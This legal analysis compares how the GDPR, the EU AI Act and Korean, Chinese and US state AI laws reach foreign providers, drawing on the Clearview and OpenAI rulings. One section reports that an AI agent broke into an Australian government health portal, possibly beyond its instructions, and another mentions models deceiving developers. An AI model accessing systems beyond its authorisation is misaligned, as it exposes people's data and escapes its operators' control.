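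P's case is easy to decide if it charges €20 a month and lists Italy among its supported countries. It is harder if P releases a free preview in English, does not advertise abroad and accepts sign-ups from anywhere. The Board excludes services that reach people in the EU only inadvertently or incidentally. P could rely on that exclusion for its first few hundred Italian users, but the argument would sound much weaker once P could see a million accounts with Italian telephone numbers.

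The Board noted that the GDPR's monitoring test does not expressly require an intention to target people in the EU. However, the Board expects the company to have a purpose for collecting data about people's behaviour and reusing it later, for example to build profiles of them. Its examples of monitoring include tracking people online with cookies, following their location for marketing, and closed-circuit television (CCTV). A company that monitors people in the EU may therefore come under the GDPR even if it is not trying to sell them anything.

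### How far an order may reach

Whether a law applies to a foreign company and where the company has to change its behaviour are separate questions. After *Google Spain*, Google removed links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but left them on google.com. The French privacy authority, the CNIL, demanded removal worldwide and in 2016 fined Google €100,000 for refusing.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide. The Court thought that EU lawmakers could have required this, because a link seen abroad can harm someone in Europe, but that they had not. Many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or balance privacy differently against the public's access to information. Google therefore had to remove the links from its sites for all member states. Where necessary, it also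 had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people searching in the EU from finding the links on its other sites.

The Court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case, if they first weighed privacy against freedom of information under national standards. The French Council of State annulled the fine in 2020.

This compromise works for a search engine because Google can hide a link from people in France and leave its index as it is. P could do the same with a chatbot's answers. But an order to remove someone's data from the model itself would affect users everywhere, as rules on training data do.

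### Clearview's database of faces

Clearview AI, an American company with no office in Europe, is a test case for how far the monitoring rule extends. Its crawlers copy photographs from public websites, along with details such as the web address, accompanying text and any social media profile name. Its software discards pictures without a face and turns each remaining face into a list of numbers, so that similar faces have similar numbers. A police force or security agency can upload a photograph of an unknown person and receive up to 120 similar pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

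The Upper Tribunal set out the facts in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the leading British ruling on the company. In October 2022 Clearview's database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Clearview let a few British clients try the service in 2019 and 2020, and they made 721 searches. By the time the British regulator acted, the company's clients were in the United States and other countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

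In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800, or about €9 million, in May 2022 and told it to stop collecting the data of people in the UK and delete what it had. These penalties total about €105 million, although collecting them from a company with no European office is a separate problem.

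Britain had kept a near-copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Clearview argued that neither version applied to it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, agreed that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. The tribunal found that Clearview's processing was related to its clients' monitoring of people in the UK, so being abroad did not exempt it, but thought the GDPR did not cover work for foreign police and security agencies.

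### What the Upper Tribunal decided

The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled in its favour on jurisdiction. They first considered whether the GDPR exempts foreign police work. The GDPR excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the judges interpreted this as dividing responsibilities between the EU and its member states, which keep control of matters such as their own national security. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover foreign governments or their suppliers. Both sides accepted that the GDPR did not apply to the foreign governments themselves, and Clearview argued that comity should also protect a company whose work was so closely tied to theirs. The judges disagreed because Clearview was a private company processing data on its own account.

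They then held that Clearview was itself monitoring people. The First-tier Tribunal had thought that turning faces into numbers and sorting them revealed nothing about anyone's behaviour. Clearview added that monitoring means actively watching someone, and that none of its staff could see the data. The ICO's barrister replied that a hotel with a CCTV camera running in its lobby is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever looks at the recording, because it records them in case someone needs the footage later. The judges agreed. Clearview's files could show a person's job, relationships and arrests before any client searched for that person.

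Clearview also pointed out that it sorted its pictures by face, not by behaviour. The Upper Tribunal replied that anyone who wants to monitor people would sort the data by person. The judges relied on the fact that Clearview not only gathered the pictures but also analysed, sorted and stored them so that clients could search them. They did not hold that merely gathering data always amounts to monitoring, and accepted that the Board's Guidelines and an earlier Court of Appeal case suggested it does not.

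Finally, the judges held that Clearview would be covered even if only its clients did the monitoring. Clearview had argued that "related to" introduces both halves of Article 3(2) and must mean the same in each. On that view, if the rule on offering services covers only the company that makes the offer, the rule on monitoring should cover only whoever does the monitoring. The judges thought the words only require a connection, which the two halves then describe differently. In an example the Board had given, the GDPR covers both a Canadian developer who uses an app to monitor people in the EU and the American firm that maintains the app for the developer. The First-tier Tribunal had added that, without this reading, companies could avoid the law by having one firm collect the data and another do the monitoring.

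The main disagreement was over how courts should read a law that applies abroad. Clearview's barrister conceded that she would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the case. She argued that courts should choose the narrowest reading the words allow, out of respect for other countries (comity) and so that foreign companies can predict their duties. The judges considered comity but refused to strain the wording of a provision that lawmakers had expressly written to apply abroad.

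The result is hard on Clearview because it cannot simply leave the market, as Goldsmith said CompuServe could leave Germany. Clearview had already stopped serving British clients, but its crawlers still collected British faces, and it can't easily tell which faces are British. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois and began to exclude pictures that appeared to come from that state, partly by using the location that cameras sometimes record in a photograph's file. Only about 2% of its 20 billion images carried that information, so it would have to rely on cruder clues, such as place names in web addresses, for the rest. A provider that geoblocks its customers usually knows which country they are in, but a company that copies the web knows much less about where the people in its data are.

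A critic can still reply that Clearview chose to collect everyone's face, and that a company should not escape a law because it built a system that cannot comply with it. That argument is weaker when the company's link to the country is accidental. The First-tier Tribunal thought that foreign police investigating crimes in their own countries were less likely to find a match with someone in the UK.

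Clearview obtained permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The court must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments puts it outside the law's scope, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened on the ICO's side, argued that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the judges find that it monitors people itself. Clearview told the court that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

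No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the company broke the law and deserved the fine. More than four years after the ICO acted, the British courts have considered only whether it had jurisdiction.

### OpenAI and the Italian authority

The GDPR also determines which European authority acts against a foreign company. Under its one-stop shop, the authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment takes the lead. This applies only to companies that have such an establishment. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, acquired one while Italy was investigating it.

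OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the company had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault in the service exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI, which had no office in Italy, from processing the data of people there. It suspended the ban on 11 April and gave the company a list of requirements, including a publicity campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT used their data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI responded within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and introducing age checks.

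In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 fault to the Garante or run the publicity campaign. It ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

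OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as an EU establishment on 15 February 2024. OpenAI argued that from then on only the Irish authority could decide the case. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, agreed and annulled the whole decision.

The judge, Damiana Colla, relied largely on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, if a company from outside Europe creates its main or only establishment in the EU during an investigation, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but it made its final decision almost nine months after Ireland had recognised the establishment.

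The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the breaches it regarded as continuing and keeping those it considered finished before 15 February 2024. For example, a missed deadline for reporting a fault is finished once the deadline passes, whereas a misleading privacy notice continues to break the law for as long as it stays online. The Garante pointed out that the Board had said the question arose "mainly" with continuing breaches.

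The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought the division would force a court to decide what kind of breach had occurred before it could know whether the authority had power to investigate, and could leave two authorities handling parts of one case. Other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The GDPR allows some exceptions, such as urgent measures or a case that affects people in only one country, but she found none applied.

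Her reading of "mainly" is sound, but the same paragraph of the opinion contains a sentence that helps the Garante. The Board wrote that a company's establishment can change in the middle of a case only if the breaches take place over a period of time. The judge treated this as an explanation of why the problem usually arises with continuing breaches. It could equally mean that the Board had only continuing breaches in mind. The opinion is not binding, as she acknowledged, and the GDPR does not expressly deal with a change of establishment.

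Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that the judge took power away from the Garante without showing how the Irish authority could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and the conduct in 2022 and 2023 was over before Ireland recognised one. They fear that no authority can now punish a breach that ended before the company had an EU establishment. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. If DeepSeek had an establishment recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, every pending case would fail under the Rome court's reasoning. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

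The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) offers a less worrying prediction, that the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches, since the court annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Both predictions depend on whether Ireland claims power over conduct that has already ended, and an Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch would answer that question. When the Rome court ruled, no other European authority had published a final decision about the launch.

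The judgment also leaves open whether OpenAI was targeting Italians from the first day. OpenAI had disputed that the GDPR applied to it from 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to gather user comments. The judge did not have to deal with that argument because she annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. The day after the ruling, the Garante could not say whether it would challenge the judgment. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

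### One authority or many

A provider with no EU establishment may have to answer to the data-protection authority of every member state whose people it affects. Clearview's four EU fines came from separate investigations of a single database. If it had run its European business from a real establishment in Dublin, the Irish authority would have led one case, probably ending in one fine. The table shows how P's position changes, assuming it serves people across the EU.

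| P's position | Who may act against P under the GDPR |
| --- | --- |
| No establishment in the EU | The authority of each affected country, on its own territory |
| Ireland recognises an establishment while another country's case is pending | The Irish authority takes over that case, on the Rome court's reading |
| Ireland recognises an establishment after another country's final decision | The earlier decision stands |
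| Establishment in Ireland, but the problem affects people in only one other country | That country's authority, unless the Irish authority chooses to take the case |
| Urgent need to protect people's rights | Any affected country's authority, for up to three months on its own territory |

An establishment must carry out real activity. In February 2024 the Board advised that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions about how the company uses personal data and has the power to have them carried out. P could not get a lead authority for its whole business by moving its European headquarters to a letterbox address in Dublin. Appointing a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires many foreign companies to do, does not create an establishment either. The Rome court took the Irish authority's recognition as its starting point and did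 not examine what OpenAI's Irish company decided.

The lead authority also sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if it rejects their objections, the Board decides the dispute. In 2023 the Board required the Irish authority to fine Meta, the owner of Facebook, over transfers of data to the United States, which led to a fine of €1.2 billion. Unlike the country-of-origin principle, the one-stop shop does not change which rules apply, so a company that chooses Ireland chooses only which authority leads the investigation.

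The choice can still matter, because authorities differ in their staff, speed and priorities. Critics have long complained that American technology companies set up in Dublin partly for this reason. The Irish record on AI is mixed. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause, for almost a year, its plans to train AI on European users' public posts. In 2024 it went to court to stop the social network X from using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case ended in a fine, so there is no formal ruling against either company that other providers would have to consider.

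### From personal data to AI safety

The test for offering a service would work well for most consumer chatbots. A regulator can see the price, languages, advertisements and list of supported countries without entering P's offices. P can check the same facts before launch, which answers much of the complaint that a foreign provider cannot know whose law applies to it.

The Upper Tribunal's reading of "related to" would also help the law reach a service's suppliers. Suppose the firm in country B uses P's model to track what its clients' employees in country C do online. P has no customers in C and did not aim at it. If C had the same law, P could still be covered, because it processes the employees' data for a service that monitors them. P might not know about the monitoring, just as Clearview argued that it could not know what its clients did with a search result.

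Clearview's case is less relevant to the data companies use to train chatbots. P may also copy billions of web pages, some of them about people in Europe, but it does not normally index them by person so that customers can look someone up. A European authority would do better to argue that P's training relates to the service it later offers to Europeans. But the people in the training data may not be the people who use the chatbot, and an English court has so far assumed, without deciding, that this does not matter.

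The biggest difference is that the GDPR applies only where a company processes personal data, whereas a model can harm people whose data its provider never held. Suppose a criminal in country A uses P's model to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers in country C. P has no users in C, has not monitored anyone there and may hold no information about the patients. Neither half of Article 3(2) would apply to P with respect to the patients, though they suffer far more than someone whose photograph is stored in a database and never viewed. A safety law that used the GDPR's test would not cover them, while one based on effects would, but would give P much less warning of whose law it must follow.

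Models that anyone can download are another gap. If P publishes the file and a stranger runs it on a computer in Milan, P does not receive the stranger's questions or process data about anyone mentioned in them. The GDPR may still apply to the training, or to the file itself if someone can extract personal data from it. The Board said in December 2024 that authorities must judge case by case whether that is possible. Even then, the GDPR would not make P responsible for what the stranger does with the answers.

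A shared lead authority is also harder to arrange for AI safety outside the EU, between countries that have no common regulation or court. They would need to agree on when responsibility passes from one authority to another. If the responsible authority depended on where the provider was established on the day of an incident, a later move would not interrupt the case. A provider with no establishment in any of these countries that day would still have to deal with every country's authority.

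## Which facts bring a provider under an AI safety law

Lawmakers had to choose which facts connect a foreign provider to their territory, because AI safety laws do not depend on whether a company holds personal data. In the EU, the main fact is whether the provider put its model on the European market. South Korea's law applies to activity abroad that affects Korea's market or users. New York's law depends on whether someone develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. Colorado's depends on whether the company does business there, and California's does not specify a territorial connection.

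### Putting a model on the European market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is established. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Placing either on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether for sale or for free. The Act sets no minimum number of customers.

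Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, explain their models' abilities and limits to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

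The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, tell the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider with no EU office therefore faces fewer regulators than it would under the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. P would deal with one regulator for its model and its chatbot, even without a European office. A firm that builds its own product on P's model would normally answer to a national authority.

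The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's new powers. They also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

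Foreign providers have a reason to enter the EU market before the high-risk duties start. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system there before then can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Output used in Europe

The AI Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a European company could otherwise avoid the law by sending its data to a contractor abroad, which would run a high-risk system there and send back the results. Suppose a bank in Madrid hires an Indian company to score loan applicants. The Indian company has never sold software in Europe, but the Act covers it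 because the bank uses the scores in Spain. The company has no high-risk duties until December 2027, so for now the clause matters mainly for banned practices and transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine.

Recital 22 describes the output as "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that someone uses it there. Suppose a consultant in Chile asks P's chatbot to write a market study and, without P's knowledge, emails it to a client in Lisbon. The Act applies to P under the article's wording but not under the recital's. The EU's courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions but not to override clear ones, so P could not safely rely on the recital. The recital's version is fairer to P and would still cover the Indian company.

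The output clause applies to AI systems and does not mention models. If the consultant had used another company's product built on P's model, that company would be the provider of the system and P would fall outside the clause. This answers part of the American complaint that European law reaches companies whose customers' customers are in Europe.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, it applies to AI activities that affect the country's market or users. This is the effects doctrine without the requirement that the effects be substantial. The law covers anyone in the AI business, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that it expressly includes foreign companies whose systems may affect Korean users.

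The duties depend on the type of system. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. High-impact systems need risk management, human oversight and records. These include systems for hiring, loans, medical devices and nuclear safety, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks of the largest systems, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes as those that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, use the most advanced technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

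A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months. Before the law took effect, ITIF argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that stricter oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact, not on the company's size or location.

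South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act. It can suspend a dangerous service and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000), according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Suspension is the greater threat to a large provider. During 2026, the ministry is generally holding back fines and investigations, except after serious harm such as a death.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, with no size threshold. Providers must follow the state's content rules, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, to have other bodies take technical measures against it. In practice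 this means blocking the service, which does not require the provider's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

### California, New York and Colorado

California's law on the most powerful models, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a general-purpose model, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents.

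Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting the companies in their group, have further duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these large developers. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

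California's courts would probably apply SB 53 to a laboratory in Seoul only if it had a link to the state, such as Californian users, because they presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it makes that intention clear. Read literally, the law would require the laboratory to publish a safety plan even if it had never had a Californian customer. The law does not specify how many Californian users would be enough.

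New York copied most of California's SB 53 into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds but, unlike California's law, applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

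The regulator is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Every two years, a large developer must file a statement with the office that names its owners and three contacts. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The developer must list any offices it has in New York, but it does not need to have one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For breaches of the safety duties, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

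The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. It applies to developers and deployers of any size "doing business in Colorado". Developers must tell the businesses that use their software its purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limits. Deployers must notify the people concerned and, after an adverse decision, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

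A general chatbot falls outside the Colorado law if its provider does not offer it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A component supplier is also exempt if it does not know that its component is part of a decision tool. P can therefore avoid most of the law by writing its terms carefully. Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

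### Local sales and total size

SB 53's main duties apply to a developer based on the size of its model and its worldwide revenue, while South Dakota's sales tax applies to a remote seller based on what it sells in the state. The RAISE Act's thresholds also measure something different from those in tax law.

Suppose two foreign companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. One earns $400 million a year, of which $60 million comes from California. The other earns $600 million, of which $50,000 comes from California. Only the second has to publish a safety plan under SB 53. A threshold like South Dakota's would cover only the first, because it has more than $100,000 of local sales.

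SB 53's approach makes sense for the risks it addresses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers Californians whether or not its developer has customers in California. Total revenue is also a better guide than local sales to whether a company can afford to write a safety plan. P can work out whether the law covers it before it releases a model, without counting its users in each state.

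A company's size does not show that it has any connection with California, so New York's clause on models developed, deployed or operating in the state is useful. Size is also an imperfect measure of danger, since developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

South Korea combines the two approaches. Its threshold of one million daily users counts only users in Korea. Unlike most tax thresholds, it would cover a free chatbot that earned nothing there.

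### Provider P under each clause

Suppose countries A, B and C each copied these clauses into their own law. P still works from A and sells in B, where a firm uses P's model to serve clients in C. But P now also has some customers in A and is large enough to pass every size threshold. The table shows whether each country's law would apply to P.

| Clause | A's law | B's law | C's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
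| EU: placing on the market | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU: output used there | No, it covers only foreign companies | Yes, for the chatbot | No, but it applies to the firm in B |
| South Korea: effect on market or users | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| China: service to the local public | Yes | Yes | No |
| California: size, with no mention of place | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| New York: developed, deployed or operating there | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
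| Colorado: doing business there | Only for tools sold for decisions | Only for tools sold for decisions | No |

Country B can regulate P under every clause except Colorado's, where it depends on what P sells. This matches the view that the users' country should make the rules. P would therefore usually have to follow B's law as well as A's.

The results for A depend on P having customers there. If P sold only abroad, A's copy of the European market clause would probably not cover the exported model, because P would not have placed it on A's market. New York's clause, if A copied it, would still apply because P develops the model in A. That clause in effect combines the home-country and users'-country views, since it lets New York supervise laboratories in the state for everyone's benefit and foreign laboratories for New Yorkers' benefit.

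C has only a weak basis for jurisdiction over P. A clause like South Korea's would give C its best argument, because P's model affects C's market through the firm in B. But that clause mentions only effects on the market and users, and the Korean law defines users as people who receive AI products or services. It has a separate term for people whom AI seriously affects. A job applicant in C whom the firm's software rejected would be an affected person, not a user, so C would have to argue that P had affected its market. C has a much stronger case against the firm, because the European output clause would apply directly.

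### Models that other companies host

The clauses are harder to apply when P publishes its model as a file that anyone can download. Suppose a hosting company in Ohio runs the model and sells access to New Yorkers. The RAISE Act covers models operating in New York and does not require the developer to be the one operating them, so the hosting company's actions could bring P under the law. The duty to file a statement is narrower, applying only if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York. A download in Brooklyn might count as deployment there, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying. P could argue that it published the file to the world and did nothing in New York.

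The hosting company would not have to write a safety plan, because it would not be a frontier developer. The New York and California laws both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. A company that downloads P's model and adjusts it slightly has used far fewer. If P ignored the law from abroad, nobody in New York would have to write a safety plan for the model, even though New Yorkers used it every day.

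European law has a similar gap. Publishing a model free of charge counts as placing it on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training data summary, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, which is far more than most hosts use.

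Under the same guidelines, if P clearly excludes the EU when it publishes the file, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider in P's place. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models exclude the EU in this way, refusing rights to people and companies based there. The guidelines put responsibility on the company that chose to serve Europeans, though it may know little about how P trained the model.

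Once a model is public, its developer can do less about misuse. The preamble to the 2026 amendments recognises this when discussing the ban on systems that make intimate images without consent. A provider that runs its system through a website could monitor misuse there. For an open-source release, corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. The provider remains responsible for safeguards it could have built in before release, such as removing certain images from the training data.

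### Users behind a VPN

Suppose P refuses to serve the EU and blocks European network addresses. A student in Milan gets round the block with a VPN and opens a free account. P has probably not placed its chatbot on the European market, because it did not supply the service for use there. The output clause is more likely to apply, since the student uses the chatbot's answers in Italy. If the article's wording prevails over that of recital 22, one student with a VPN could bring P under the AI Act, and P would have no reliable way to prevent it.

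A European authority would be unlikely to pursue P over one student. The harder case is a provider that blocks European addresses but accepts Italian bank cards and can see thousands of accounts with Italian telephone numbers. That provider knows it has users in Italy, so the block looks like a formality. P's best protection is to act on whatever evidence it has, even though some users will still get past the block.

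VPNs also make thresholds that count local users less reliable. Suppose P sees 900,000 daily users with Korean network addresses. If 15% of its Korean users connect through servers abroad, the real total is about 1,059,000 (900,000 ÷ 0.85), above Korea's threshold of one million, but neither P nor the ministry can tell. Thresholds based on a company's total size avoid this problem because P's revenue and computing power don't depend on where its users appear to be.

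### The Medicare portal breach

Every clause discussed so far assumes that a person chose to use the service. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, can cause harm in a country where nobody is using it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

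OpenAI had a presence in Australia. It announced in August 2025 that it would open a Sydney office, and in December it launched OpenAI for Australia, a programme that included plans for a large data centre. It also had many Australian customers. Australian authorities therefore probably had a local business to approach, although an office does not establish which company in the group was responsible for the agent. But the breach did not depend on the office or the customers, and an agent could just as easily break into a portal in a country where its developer had neither.

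Australia had no general AI safety law at the time. If it had copied the clauses above, and the agent's developer had no business in the country, the European market clause would not have applied, because the developer had not offered the agent in Australia. The output clause would have fit badly, since nobody in Australia used the agent's output. South Korea's clause would have required an effect on Australia's market or users, and the patients whose records were in the portal were not users of the agent.

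The clause in New York's RAISE Act comes closest to covering a provider because of where its agent acts. One could argue that an agent sending commands to a government computer in Sydney is operating partly in Australia. A developer would reply that a model operates where its servers are, and the Act does not define "operating". The argument for the wider reading is that the agent endangers people in the place where it acts, whereas a developer can put its servers almost anywhere.

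Other Australian laws do apply to conduct abroad. The computer offences in the Criminal Code apply if the result of the conduct occurs in Australia, an example of the effects doctrine. But prosecutors must prove that a person intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. If the agent went beyond its instructions, perhaps nobody at the developer had that intention. The Privacy Act requires no such proof, but it applies to a foreign company only if the company carries on business in Australia.

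Even if an AI law had applied, it might not have led to earlier disclosure of the breach. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a critical safety incident normally involves a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects would usually not qualify, so the developer would not have to report it within New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover a leak of health records. The AI Act generally exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions.

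The usual objection to the effects doctrine is that a provider cannot know in advance whose law applies. This is a good objection to rules that differ between countries, such as age limits for chatbots, but a much weaker one to laws against breaking into computers, which is a crime almost everywhere. A developer does not need to study Australian law to know that its agent should not break into a government health portal. It may not know which country the agent will reach, but it decides what access to give the agent and how closely to watch it.

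## Can one US state's AI law govern a model used in every state?

Even if a state's AI law covers a provider by its terms, a federal court may stop the state from enforcing it. One of the main arguments for a provider in another state is that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from the Constitution even where Congress has passed no law. The doctrine is hard to apply to AI because all of a provider's users share one model. If Colorado makes a California provider change how it trains its model, people in Ohio get the changed model too.

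### How courts test a state law

A judge first asks whether the law discriminates against businesses from other states, and laws that do so rarely survive. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let local wineries ship wine to customers but kept most outside wineries from doing so. State AI laws usually impose the same duties on local and outside companies, and a state does not discriminate merely because all the companies it regulates are based elsewhere. In 1978 the Court let Maryland ban oil refiners from running petrol stations, although Maryland had no refiners of its own.

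Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its melons in Arizona, so that the boxes would carry the state's name, although the company already packed them 31 miles away in California. Obeying would have meant building a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that Arizona's interest in its reputation for good melons did not justify that cost.

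When a court weighs a state law's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce, it counts only the benefits within that state. When Illinois tried to regulate company takeovers across the country, the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the state had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. This makes it harder to defend AI safety laws that mostly benefit people in other states. Suppose Colorado requires a test that costs a provider $10 million and prevents $3 million of harm in Colorado and $100 million in other states. The test prevents far more harm than it costs, but a judge who follows the Illinois case would compare $10 million with $3 million. *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in The Regulatory Review, quotes the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who said it would protect everyone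 in the "city, state, country, and world". In court, New York would do better to emphasize the law's benefits to its own residents.

Some cases went further and held that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, even if the law's benefits outweigh its burdens. In the leading case, *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made brewers promise that their prices there were no higher than in the neighbouring states. A brewer could not set a price in Massachusetts without considering what it had promised in Connecticut. The Court said that judges should look at a law's practical effect, and at what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

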